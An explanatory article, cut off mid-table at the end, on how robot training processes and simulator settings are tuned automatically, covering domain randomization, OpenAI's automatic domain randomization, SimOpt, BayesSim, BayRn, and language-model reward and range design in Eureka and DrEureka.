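# Robots that modify their own training process and simulator settings

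## What does it mean for a robot to change its own training process?

Many of today's robots run on control software produced by a training process. That process consists of data, a way of scoring behaviour, usually a simulator, a rule for adjusting the software, and the code that runs all of these. Engineers normally set up the process by hand and leave it unchanged while the robot's behaviour improves. In a smaller group of systems, the process itself also changes automatically. For example, an algorithm might widen the range of simulated floors, or a language model might rewrite the scoring formula.

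The common description "robots that modify their own training" is loose, and the field has not agreed on a more precise one. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "self-improving robotic systems" among several labels that authors use without consistent boundaries. We can clear up most of the ambiguity with one example, a four-legged robot (quadruped) that has to learn to walk in simulation before anyone switches on the real machine.

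### A quadruped learns to walk

The quadruped carries sensors for its joint angles and the tilt of its body. Many times a second its policy, the program that turns observations into actions, reads these sensors and sends the next command to the leg motors. In most current work the policy is a neural network, so its behavior depends on its weights, the thousands of numbers inside it. At the start of training the weights are random, so the robot collapses.

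To get from collapsing to walking, training needs a score. A reward function supplies one at every step, for example:

reward = forward speed − 0.01 × energy used − 10 × (1 if the robot has just fallen, otherwise 0)

These coefficients are invented, but every real project has to pick some, and the choice affects which behavior scores best. If the energy penalty is large enough, a robot scores highest by standing still.

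Reinforcement learning turns the score into behaviour. The policy selects actions partly at random, and an update rule shifts its weights so that actions that scored higher than its usual choice become more likely. After enough rounds, the policy produces a gait that nobody programmed.

Training can take millions of steps. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note that each attempt on hardware takes time and supervision, wears the robot, and requires a reset to a usable starting position. The quadruped therefore practises in a simulator, a program that computes how its body would move given physical quantities such as floor friction, trunk mass and motor strength. The simulator settings are these quantities and the ranges they are drawn from.

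A simulator's settings never exactly match the real world. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes how simulators idealize or ignore seemingly minor factors such as friction, noise and sensor delay, and how the mismatch then affects whatever trains on the simulated data. The result is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the physical robot. For example, a quadruped trained only on one perfectly uniform floor may learn a gait that works only on that floor.

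Domain randomization is a common remedy. Engineers specify a range for friction, perhaps 0.3 to 1.2, rather than a single value, and the simulator draws a new value for each attempt. A policy that can walk under all of these conditions has a fair chance of walking in the real world, if real conditions fall within the range. Lighting and textures in camera images can be randomized too, but physical quantities matter more for walking. Liu and David cite a robot hand from OpenAI that practised on simulated objects of random size, mass and friction and then handled physical ones. Luo and colleagues note that overly wide ranges use up simulated practice and can make the task needlessly hard to learn, so someone has to decide how wide to make them.

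### Training as a function

It helps to write the whole arrangement as a function:

policy = A(simulator settings, reward, data, update rule)

Running A means running the inner loop, which simulates some walking, scores it, adjusts the weights, and repeats until the computing budget runs out, then returns a policy. A robot that learns purely by trial and error gets most of its data from its own attempts, so "data" here means the choices about which experience it learns from: the terrains it practises on, the poses it starts in, any recorded demonstrations, and which attempts count towards an update. The size of each weight adjustment is part of the update rule. The training code is the body of A, the program that calls everything else in order.

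Luo and colleagues divide the training process slightly differently. They write the learning procedure as P = (c, e, d, u), where c determines what experience to collect, e evaluates the outcomes, d selects the training data and u applies the update. The friction range of the simulated floor would fall under c, because it sets which floors the robot encounters.

An outer loop around A changes one of A's inputs or its code, runs A again, and compares the resulting policies. The editor is whatever makes the change, and it can be a search algorithm, a language model or a person. Outer loops are slow because a single step may take a complete training run. In Eurekaverse, for example, a language model generates progressively harder parkour courses for a policy to train on. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts one full run of Eurekaverse at about 15 US dollars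 in language-model fees and about 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

Domain randomization alone has no outer loop. The friction value changes with every attempt, but the range from 0.3 to 1.2 and A both stay as the engineers set them.

### Three levels of change

Changes can happen at the level of the policy, of the training process, or of the editor.

At the policy level, the weights change but A does not. All ordinary reinforcement learning belongs here. For example, a quadruped that retrains every night on the day's stumbles stays at this level if it always uses the same training script, however well it learns to walk.

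At the training level an input to A changes, or the code of A itself: a new friction range, a smaller energy penalty, a different update rule. Such a change need not be an improvement, and Luo and colleagues spell out the comparison that would show one. Take a common starting learner L₀, train it once with the old procedure P and once with the revised procedure P′, give both runs the same resources, and check whether

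J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀))

where J measures success by a standard that the editor cannot touch. For the quadruped J might be metres walked before a fall. It cannot be the reward, because the reward is one of the things an editor may rewrite. Delete the energy penalty and the same gait scores higher without the robot walking any better.

A change at the editor level alters whatever produces the edits. For example, a language model that writes reward functions might get new instructions based on its earlier failures, or a search algorithm might change its own search rule. The changed editor may not be better than the old one. Even if it is, the process counts as recursive self-improvement only if the better editor helps produce its own successor.

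Luo and colleagues call the three things that change the learner, the learning procedure and the improver. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, use only two categories. Capability-level updates change what the robot uses while it performs a task, and meta-level updates change the improvement procedure, which they write as Φ. One round of improvement then looks like this:

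(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

Θ stands for the weights of the robot's models, H for the software around them and D for the stored experience. Φ, the training process, takes itself as an input and may return a changed version. This notation keeps the definition simple by treating the training process and the program that edits it as a single object, but in practice they are usually separate programs.

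Two borderline cases help show what counts as a change to the training process. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for legged robots, infers current conditions from the robot's recent movement and adjusts its gait. The adjustment is temporary, so neither the weights nor the training process changes. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also train a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. The critic's weights change throughout training, but Zhou and colleagues do not count this as a meta-level update because a fixed procedure updates them.

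OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, from 2019, is harder to classify. It widens the range of simulated conditions as the policy becomes more competent, so the friction range changes during the project without an engineer adjusting it. Whether this counts as a change to A depends on whether A includes the widening rule. If it does, A simply ran as written. If A covers only a stretch of training at one setting, the rule changes A from outside. Both readings are defensible, so it helps to ask which rule stayed fixed in any such system.

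### Who edits what

Various editors have changed nearly every part of A. QT-Opt is a plain policy-level case, which trained a grasping policy by large-scale reinforcement learning on real robots. CUPID edits the data. It estimates how much each human demonstration contributed to a policy's later successes and failures, and uses those estimates to choose which demonstrations stay in the training set. Luo and colleagues report that success on one task with a real arm rose from 44% to 84% after 25 trial runs to guide this choice.

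In *Eureka* (2024), a language model writes the reward function as program code. The system trains policies in simulation under the candidate rewards and returns the results to the model, which then revises the reward function. *DrEureka* (2024) extends the method to simulator settings and includes a real quadruped among its test cases. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents go further and edit the training code between trials on physical robots.

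There is little evidence from real robots on changing the update rule. In 2018, Meier and colleagues built a memory of learning rates that a Kuka robot arm filled in as it worked and reused when its payload changed. The memory scaled updates to a model of the arm's dynamics, not to a policy, and Luo and colleagues point out that the gain showed up as lower prediction error rather than better control.

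Examples of systems that change the editor itself are the hardest to find. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself. One of its domains is reward design for a simulated quadruped, so it counts as an example, though only in simulation. *PhysEvo* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar on a physical arm. A single frozen model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controls the arm and, in a separate role, revises the arm's tools and written skills, as well as the diagnostic tools it uses to investigate failures. But PhysEvo has no training process to edit, because it trains no policy and keeps the model weights, robot dynamics and task evaluator off limits.

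| What changes | In the walking example | Named system | Who or what does the editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | The numbers inside the walking network | QT-Opt (real robots) | A fixed reinforcement-learning algorithm |
| Data | Which recorded walks enter training | CUPID (real arm) | A fixed statistical procedure |
| Reward | The size of the energy penalty | Eureka (simulation) | A language model with frozen weights |
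| Simulator settings | The friction range | Automatic domain randomization | A fixed rule that responds to the policy's competence |
| Update rule | How far each update moves the weights | Learning-rate memory of Meier and colleagues (real arm; trains a dynamics model, not a policy) | A learned memory, itself updated by a fixed rule |
| Training code | The script that runs the inner loop | *ENPIRE* (real robots) | Coding agents |
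| The editor, in simulation | The program that proposes new rewards | *Hyperagents* | The meta agent |
| The editor, on a physical robot that trains a policy | The same program, judged by real walking | | |

### Whether "the robot" does the editing

If "the robot" means the physical machine, hardly any of the entries in the table describe a robot modifying its own training. The quadruped's policy sends commands to motors and can't read or change the friction range or the reward code. A separate program does the editing, normally on another computer. A Eurekaverse run, for example, uses eight graphics processors, which are too many for a walking robot to carry. *ENPIRE* puts the editing program physically closer to the robot, since each station has its own robot, computer and coding agent, but the agent and the policy are still different programs. PhysEvo is a partial exception because the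 same model acts and edits, though with separate contexts and tools for the two roles.

Zhou and colleagues count an outside process, such as a training server or a code-editing agent, as part of the system when the improvement procedure calls on it and it writes into the state that the next generation inherits. By that rule, the quadruped, its simulator and the language model that writes its rewards can form one system, and that system does edit its own training. The definition is reasonable as long as claims about the whole system aren't then treated as claims about the robot alone.

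Even in the larger system, people choose the goals. Eureka ranks its rewards by a measure of task success that researchers specified. In *ENPIRE*, people supply the task objective, the demonstrations and the hardware, and the coding agents cannot modify the services that check whether an attempt succeeded. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had a coding agent run more than 70 experiments on simulated quadruped walking, with a human giving the high-level direction. Zhou and colleagues observe that people still design most training pipelines and make the final choice of which update to adopt.

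The robot is separate from the system that edits its training, which limits how much an improvement in one helps the other. A quadruped that learns to walk flawlessly does not get better at writing reward functions, because a language model writes them. That model may have more notes to consult on its tenth attempt than on its first, but in Eureka its weights are the same. This leaves open whether a change to the training process ever makes the next change better, or whether these systems carry out a search, sometimes a very effective one, whose quality their designers settled before the first run.

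## How can simulator settings be tuned automatically?

Simulator settings are a convenient place to start on that question because the editor is usually a short rule or a standard search algorithm, and anyone can read what it does. *BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) describes the usual manual routine, in which an engineer guesses the ranges for domain randomization, trains a policy, tries it on the robot, and changes the ranges if it fails. Researchers at NVIDIA and OpenAI automated this routine in several ways in 2018 and 2019. Their methods are old by the field's standards, but they show the main options.

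### One problem inside another

Write ξ for one complete set of simulator settings and p_φ for the distribution from which each attempt draws it, where φ stands for the numbers that describe the distribution. For a single uniform range, φ is just the two endpoints. Let R(π, ξ) be the return, meaning the total reward that policy π collects during one attempt in the world ξ. Training under domain randomization then looks for

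π_φ = the policy π that maximises E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p_φ

where E means the average over all the draws. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, state the training problem in this form. The policy carries the subscript φ because a different distribution produces a different policy.

The second problem is to choose the distribution:

φ* = the φ that maximises R_real(π_φ)

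Here R_real is the average return on the physical robot. The first formula describes the inner loop and the second describes the outer loop. Nobody can write R_real as a formula, and measuring it for a single φ takes a complete training run followed by trials on hardware. An automatic method therefore has to replace R_real with something easier to measure or work with very few measurements of it.

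Domain randomization averages over the draws, whereas robust control, an older engineering approach, designs for the worst world in the set. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, point out that worst-case design comes with guarantees but tends to produce overcautious controllers, while averaging is easy to run on graphics processors but mostly lacks guarantees. They prove a guarantee for averaging in the simple case of linear systems with a quadratic cost. If each training step draws new systems, the controller converges to within any chosen tolerance of the best one. The proof requires a starting controller that already stabilizes every system in the family, and the systems' coefficients can differ by no more than about 1/50,000. A friction range of 0.3 to 1.2 is far too wide for the proof to cover, so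 the case for domain randomization on real robots remains empirical.

### Too narrow and too wide

An invented example shows how the range determines which behaviour scores higher. Suppose the quadruped can learn either of two gaits. A long stride scores 10 points on any floor with friction of at least 0.6, but 0 on more slippery floors because the robot falls. A cautious shuffle scores 7 points on every floor.

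If the engineer sets the friction range to 0.6–1.2, the stride averages 10 points and training settles on it, but the robot falls over on a real floor with friction 0.5. With a range of 0.3–1.2, a third of the simulated floors are too slippery for the stride. Its average drops to 6.7, so training settles on the shuffle, which scores 7. The robot can now handle the floor at 0.5, but on a floor at 0.9 it scores 7 points when the stride would score 10. If the range extends down to ice on which no gait can stand, attempts there score 0 whatever the policy does, so they use computing time and the policy learns nothing from them.

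The harm from training without any variety in the simulator is clearest in vision. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), a neural network had to estimate the orientation of a cube from camera images. When it was trained without randomization, its estimates were off by about 4 degrees on simulated images but by about 129 degrees on real ones, which made them useless there. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

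Chebotar and colleagues had the opposite problem. In a task where the robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole, they drew the sizes and rope properties from very wide ranges. Many of the simulated worlds had no solution because the peg was too big for the hole or the rope was too short. In a simulated drawer-opening task, they varied only the cabinet's sideways position. The policy learned to open the drawer when the position had a standard deviation of 2 cm. As they raised the standard deviation towards 10 cm, the policies became conservative, reaching the handle but failing to open the drawer.

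### Automatic domain randomization, step by step

OpenAI's automatic domain randomization (ADR) gradually widens the ranges of simulator settings based only on how well the policy performs in simulation, without using R_real. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), presents this gradual widening as a way to avoid choosing between ranges that are too narrow and ranges that are too wide.

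The robot was a five-fingered hand holding a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary solver software worked out which moves to make. The policy had to carry them out with the fingers, and each move was either a flip of the whole cube or a quarter turn of its top face. ADR adjusted the settings as follows:

1. Every range starts with zero width, at a value calibrated to the real hand.
2. For a test, ADR selects one setting at random and then, with equal probability, its lower or its upper edge. It fixes the setting at that edge and draws all the others from their current ranges.
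3. The policy attempts the task in this world, and ADR stores the number of successful moves under that edge.
4. Once an edge has 240 results, ADR averages them. At 20 successes or more, the edge moves outward by 0.02. At 10 or fewer it moves inward by 0.02, and anywhere in between it stays put. The stored results are then cleared.

About half of all attempts are edge tests of this kind, and the rest draw every setting from inside its range. Reinforcement learning updates the policy using both kinds of attempt.

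The step of 0.02 is not in units of friction. Akkaya and colleagues compute the sliding friction of the cube as

friction = x₀ · e^λ

where x₀ is the default value and λ is the number that ADR controls. A step of 0.02 therefore changes friction by about 2%. Take an invented default of 0.70 and suppose that training has been going for a while, so that λ runs from −0.20 to 0.30 and friction from 0.573 to 0.945. Three rounds might go like this:

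| Round | Edge under test | Average successes over 240 attempts | What ADR does | Friction range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper, λ = 0.30 | 23.5 | Widens to λ = 0.32 | 0.573–0.964 |
| 2 | Lower, λ = −0.20 | 14.0 | Leaves the edge alone | 0.573–0.964 |
| 3 | Lower, λ = −0.20 | 8.6 | Narrows to λ = −0.18 | 0.585–0.964 |

It may seem odd that the policy does worse in round 3 than in round 2 on the same slippery cube. But all the other settings keep changing too. If the ranges for cube size and motor delay have grown in the meantime, a friction of 0.573 now comes in harder combinations. (Anyone who implements the method should note that the printed pseudocode adds the step at both edges. At the lower edge, widening has to mean subtracting it.)

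The ranges widen slowly. Even if the policy passes every test, doubling the upper limit of one friction range requires widening it 35 times, which takes 8,400 test attempts, a number practical only in simulation.

ADR also does not restrict settings to realistic values. By the end of training on the cube, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although the real hand would only operate in Earth's gravity of 9.8. Akkaya and colleagues were happy with this because they wanted worlds so varied that the policy could not memorise a solution for each and would have to use its memory to adapt during an attempt.

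### How well the hand did

In the real-world test, the robot hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it in a fixed way, which Akkaya and colleagues treat as being as hard as solving a scrambled cube. The full scramble took 43 successful moves, and completing 22 counted as half the scramble. Each row below comes from ten attempts.

| How the ranges were set | Where the face angles came from | Average successful moves | Half scramble | Full scramble |
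|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, two weeks of training | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months (XL) | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months (XXL) | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months (XXL) | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 60% and 20% success rates in OpenAI's announcement came from tests with a modified cube that sent its face angles over Bluetooth. The 20% rate represents two successes in ten attempts. With cameras alone, the same policy never completed the full scramble in ten attempts.

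Only the first two rows of the table compare policies with equal training time and computing power, and there ADR raised the average from 1.8 moves to 3.8. The best policy also had months of extra training and other improvements, so its result can't be credited to ADR alone. A better test is the simpler task of turning a block to a requested orientation, with each trial capped at 50 successes in a row. After the same training time, just under 14 days, policies averaged 2.7 successes on the real hand with hand-set ranges and 13.3 with ADR. The policy from the largest ADR training run averaged 32.0.

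The block task also shows how quickly hand-tuned ranges become outdated. OpenAI had trained an earlier policy with ranges that took months of manual tuning, and it originally averaged 18.8 successes. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy on their updated hand, it averaged 4.0.

They also tested whether the gradual widening matters, or only the final ranges. They took the ranges that ADR had reached at four points, held each set fixed, and trained new policies from scratch. Policies with wider fixed ranges took longer to train, and the ADR policy improved faster than all of them. The comparison was done in simulation, but it suggests that the gradual widening itself helps.

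ADR used no robot time to adjust the ranges, but it ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, accumulating roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. Before it started, engineers recorded how the real fingers moved and fitted the simulated hand to the recordings, a procedure known as system identification. On a simplified cube, the remodelled and refitted simulated hand raised the average number of face turns from 4.8 to 14.3.

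### Letting the real robot set the distribution

ADR adjusts the simulator based on success in simulation, so it cannot detect that the real cabinet is 15 cm to the left of the simulated one. Several other methods use data from the real robot instead.

SimOpt, the method of Chebotar and colleagues, tries to make simulated motion look like real motion. One iteration has four steps. The system trains a policy on the current distribution, runs it three times on the robot, and records what the sensors observe. It then runs the same policy in simulation under thousands of different settings, and compares each simulated recording with the real ones. Finally it shifts the distribution towards the settings that gave the closest match:

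minimise E[D(τ_sim(ξ), τ_real)] over φ_new, with ξ drawn from the new distribution, subject to KL(p_new ‖ p_old) ≤ ε

τ_sim and τ_real are the two recordings. D adds up the differences between them at every moment, with weights that say how much each kind of observation counts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The limit ε is there because the policy learned under the old distribution, and its behaviour in very different worlds would say little. Strictly, each candidate distribution ought to have its own freshly trained policy. That would take far too many training runs and robot trials, so SimOpt holds the policy fixed while it updates the settings and retrains afterwards.

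Tuning required very little time on the real robot. On the peg task, two iterations (six real runs) produced a policy that got the peg into the hole in 18 of 20 trials. On the drawer task, one iteration produced a policy that succeeded in all 20 trials. Each round of training took between 7 and 22 minutes on a cluster of 64 GPUs. The robot did not have to compute a reward, but a depth camera had to track the peg and the drawer handle throughout.

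SimOpt can also shift a range of simulator settings instead of widening it. In a simulated test, Chebotar and colleagues placed the target cabinet 15 cm from its initial training position. Ordinary randomization would have needed a standard deviation of at least 10 cm to cover that distance, and training failed at that setting. SimOpt shifted the distribution to the target position in three iterations.

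Recordings can match closely even when the simulator settings are wrong. In the peg task, joint compliance and joint damping had partly opposite effects on the arm, so an error in one could mask an error in the other. In that case, the recordings determine only a combination of the two values. SimOpt describes its distribution over settings with a single Gaussian, which can represent correlated settings but not two separate clusters of plausible values.

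BayesSim, also from 2019, drops that restriction. It asks which settings are probable given what the robot did, and answers with a whole distribution, the posterior. Bayes' rule says

p(ξ | x_real) ∝ p(x_real | ξ) · p(ξ)

where x_real is the real recording and p(ξ) is the prior, the engineer's initial view of which settings are plausible. The awkward term is p(x_real | ξ), the probability of this exact recording under given settings. A simulator can produce recordings from settings, but it does not supply that probability. An older family of methods gets around the problem by guessing settings and keeping only those whose simulated recording lands close to the real one, which throws away most of the simulations.

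Ramos and colleagues instead draw many settings, simulate each one, and train a model on the resulting pairs to predict the settings from the recording. The model outputs a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent distinct possibilities, such as high friction with a light object or low friction with a heavy one. They then give the model the real recording and correct for any difference between the prior and the distribution they sampled from to get the posterior. Domain randomization samples its simulator settings from this posterior. In their experiments on control and robotics problems, policies trained this way were more robust than policies trained on the uniform prior. The method needs the robot only for a small set of recordings, and the simulations that need the most computation can all be run before the robot moves.

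Both methods evaluate a simulator by how well it reproduces motion. BayRn, short for Bayesian domain randomization, instead optimizes directly for a high return on the real robot, the goal in the second formula at the start of this section. It trains a policy under one choice of φ, runs it several times on the robot and records the average return. After repeating this for a few values of φ, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the return for each untried φ and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function uses both to select the next φ. Suppose a friction range of 0.6–1.2 gave an average return of 4 on the robot and 0.3–1.2 gave 7. The model would predict roughly 7 for 0.35–1.2 with some confidence, but it would be much less certain about 0.1–1.2, so that range might be more informative to try.

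This signal takes the most work to collect. Testing 15 candidates with five attempts each requires 15 complete training runs and 75 attempts on hardware, and a person or an automated system has to score each attempt. But it lets BayRn find settings that produce a good policy even though they are physically wrong.

The cross-entropy method is a simpler way to search for φ. It draws perhaps 20 candidates from a bell curve, scores them, keeps the best four, fits a new bell curve to those four, and repeats. It builds no model of the score, so it generally needs many more evaluations than Bayesian optimization. Testing 20 candidates with five real attempts each would take 100 attempts per round, so the method suits scores that a computer can calculate without real attempts. SimOpt uses a similar update, but weights all the samples by how well they match instead of keeping a fixed top group.

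| Method | Signal that changes the settings | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | Successes at the edges of the ranges, in simulation | None after the initial calibration |
| SimOpt | Mismatch between simulated and real recordings | Three runs per iteration |
| BayesSim | Probability of the settings given real recordings | A small set of recordings |
| BayRn | Return on the real robot | Several scored attempts for every candidate |

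### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Domain randomization has since become standard. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes an open-source training framework that copies one simulated scene thousands of times and runs the copies in parallel on graphics processors. The framework has built-in tools for domain randomization and stores each robot's default physical properties so that engineers can vary them. Projects don't have to write their own randomization code, but a person or a program still has to choose the ranges over which the properties vary.

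The speed of such simulators may matter more for automatic tuning than any particular tool. According to *Isaac Lab*, its predecessor Isaac Gym cut training times for complex robotic tasks from days to hours. Each step of a search such as BayRn includes a training run, so faster training allows many more steps in a week. One remaining inconvenience is that programs still have to access friction, masses and joint properties through the CPU, although they can read and write a robot's position and motion directly on the GPU.

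Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *DexSim2Real* that people still typically choose the ranges, and they propose a newer way to automate that choice. Whereas *DrEureka* has a language model propose ranges in text, *DexSim2Real* shows a vision-language model a rendered image next to photographs of the real scene and asks it to rate the realism from 1 to 10. A search algorithm called CMA-ES, broadly similar to the cross-entropy method, then adjusts the distribution of simulator settings to raise the rating. A bonus for variety keeps the distribution from shrinking to a single realistic-looking world.

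On six tasks with a real arm and hand, the full system succeeded 78.2% of the time on average. The average was 65.8% when ordinary randomization replaced the image ratings and 67.1% when random numbers replaced them. A version with active domain randomization reached 69.3%. This 2019 method is different from OpenAI's, which is also abbreviated ADR. It learns which settings are most informative to train on, within ranges that people set in advance.

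These figures need some caution. Zeng and colleagues tried four weights for the variety bonus and kept the one that gave 78.2%, which is also their headline result, so they appear to have tuned and tested on the same measure. The preprint also gives two different averages for one of its baselines. The ratings probably help less with friction than with lighting, though the search adjusts both, because a still image shows a lot about lighting and very little about friction.

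### What people still decide

In each of these methods, people list the settings that the editor may change. The editor can't vary an effect that is missing from the simulator. To account for such effects, Akkaya and colleagues added small neural networks with random weights that interfered with the hand's actions and pushed on the cube. ADR controlled how strongly the networks interfered, but the researchers decided to include them and chose their form.

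People also decide what counts as good enough. They set the thresholds of 20 and 10 successes by hand, along with the 240 results per edge, the step of 0.02 and the cap of 4.0 on how far any edge can move. For SimOpt's peg task, Chebotar and colleagues chose to weight an error in the peg's position 20 times as heavily as an error in a joint angle. BayesSim depends on a prior, and BayRn depends on an acquisition function and a reward that someone can measure on the robot.

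None of these methods improves its own procedure for adjusting the settings. After a thousand adjustments in a run, ADR still moves the edge of a range by 0.02 when average performance reaches 20. By then the policy is more capable and the ranges are wider, but the rule is the same. During the months of training in the Rubik's Cube project, Akkaya and colleagues manually revised the ADR algorithm, along with the simulator, the hyperparameters and the network architecture.

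## How does a language model choose simulator settings in DrEureka?

DrEureka tries to use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, as a source of the physical knowledge that an engineer relies on when setting simulator ranges by hand. For example, an engineer knows that pavement is less slippery than ice and that a running robot should hardly bounce. Automatic domain randomization works without this knowledge. It adjusts friction by about 2% when a test goes well or badly, and it would adjust gravity or the size of the cube by the same rule.

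In DrEureka, GPT-4 first writes a reward function, and the system trains a policy with it. An ordinary program then tests how far each simulator setting can change before that policy fails. Finally, GPT-4 picks which settings to randomize and a range for each, within the limits from those tests.

### Eureka's search for a reward

The first stage builds on Eureka, an earlier system from largely the same group. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error. Eureka automates the trial and error:

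1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
3. The system trains a policy with each candidate and scores the policy with a fitness function, a measure of task success that people supply.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, its score and a record of how each term of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new candidates.

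Each run has five rounds and 80 candidates in total, and Ma and colleagues made five runs per task. When they gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores instead of the record from step 4, the average normalized result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

*DrEureka* includes an example of this feedback from a task in which a quadruped balances on a yoga ball. GPT-4's first reward had terms for height, balance and smooth movement. After reading the training record, GPT-4 raised the weight on smooth movement from 0.1 to 0.5, doubled the height term and gave it an exponential form. The average task score during training rose from 116 to 408.

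Eureka's best-known result is that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, though that figure seems to include ties. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, for a total of 24 of 29, or 83%. They used training hyperparameters that engineers had tuned for the human rewards, which if anything made the comparison harder for Eureka.

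### A reward for a robot that can break

All of Eureka's tests took place in simulation, where a policy can score well by straining the motors or moving in ways that would break a real robot. DrEureka therefore adds a safety instruction to the task description. Under this instruction, a quadruped running at 2.0 metres per second should move steadily, keep its torso level and about 0.34 metres above the ground, move its legs smoothly and keep its joints within their limits.

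GPT-4's final reward for this task multiplies five terms:

reward = velocity × height × orientation × joint limits × smoothness

The reward is the product of several terms, none of which can exceed 1. The velocity term is e^(−|v − 2|), where v is the forward speed, and the height term is e^(−5|z − 0.34|), where z is the height of the torso. A robot running at 1.8 metres per second with its torso at 0.30 metres gets 0.82 for each, so its reward is at most 0.67. The joint-limit term is 1 when every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise, so one overextended joint reduces the reward for that step to 0. The human-written reward for the same robot adds twelve weighted terms, so extra speed can offset a penalty from another term.

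To isolate the effect of the safety instruction, the researchers compared policies trained with and without it, using no domain randomization in either case. The policy trained without the instruction was faster in simulation, at 1.83 metres per second against 1.70, but on the real robot it scored 0 against 1.21. It had learned to drag three feet and a hip along the ground, and the real robot fell face-first at the starting line.

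People put engineering knowledge into the instruction as well as a request for caution. They supplied the torso height of 0.34 metres and, for the yoga ball, told GPT-4 that any penalty on motor torque should have a weight near 0.00001.

### Testing one setting at a time

GPT-4 may correctly predict that a slippery floor makes running harder, but it has little basis for estimating what counts as a large joint damping value in a particular simulator. The second stage supplies this information as a reward-aware physics prior, which is a lower and an upper bound for each setting.

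To find the bounds, a program runs the policy from the first stage while varying one setting at a time and keeping the others at their defaults. At each value, it checks whether the policy still meets a human-defined success criterion. The smallest value that passes becomes the lower bound and the largest becomes the upper bound. The bounds are called "reward-aware" because they depend on the reward used to train the policy. This stage takes little compute because it involves no training.

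The procedure has two weaknesses. It tests each setting separately, so it can't detect that a policy might work with 5 kilograms of extra load and with motors at half strength, but not with both at once. It also keeps every value between the smallest and largest that passed, even if the policy failed at some values in between.

### GPT-4 picks the ranges

In the third stage, GPT-4 receives the task description and a list of settings with their bounds. The prompt includes a warning that more randomization makes the task harder to learn within a fixed computing budget. GPT-4 chooses which settings to vary and writes a range for each, with a comment giving its reason. The system collects 16 independent answers and trains policies on each one, using the reward from the first stage.

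The table shows five of the 13 settings for the running task. The last column comes from one of GPT-4's answers, which *DrEureka* prints as an example.

| Setting | Range the program searched | Bounds given to GPT-4 | Range GPT-4 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution (bounciness) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Shift in the centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
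| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

Restitution is the fraction of its speed that an object keeps after a bounce, from 0 to 1. It stayed at its default value during the first stage. In the second stage, the policy passed at both 0 and 1, so the bounds remained 0 to 1 and gave GPT-4 no new information. GPT-4 then narrowed the range to between 0 and 0.5, commenting that the task was not about bouncing, and the simulator drew values from that range during the final training.

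GPT-4 did all of the narrowing for restitution. For the centre of mass, the tests did most of the narrowing, cutting the range by a factor of 100 before GPT-4 halved it. The lower bound of 0 for friction means that the policy passed with the friction setting at zero. No robot can run on a floor with no grip, so the setting probably does not describe the whole contact between foot and floor.

In this answer, seven of GPT-4's 13 ranges are exactly half as wide as the bounds it received. A one-line rule that halves every range might do as well, but the experiments did not include one. GPT-4's answers for other tasks suggest that it does use the description, because it chose ranges that a halving rule would not have produced from the same bounds. In all three tasks the bounds for restitution were 0 to 1. For a robot hand turning a cube, GPT-4 chose 0 to 0.2 for the hand. For the yoga ball, it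 chose 0.4 to 0.9 after being told in the prompt that the real ball was bouncy and the simulated one rigid.

### The running test

The researchers tested the policies on a Unitree Go1, a small commercial quadruped, on a 5-metre track in their laboratory, with a target speed of 2 metres per second. They compared these policies with one trained using a reward and ranges that other roboticists had designed by hand for the same robot.

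| Reward | How the ranges were set | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka | No randomization | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | No randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, without bounds | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, with the untested search ranges as bounds | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| DrEureka | Random choice within the tested bounds | 0.98 | 2.81 |
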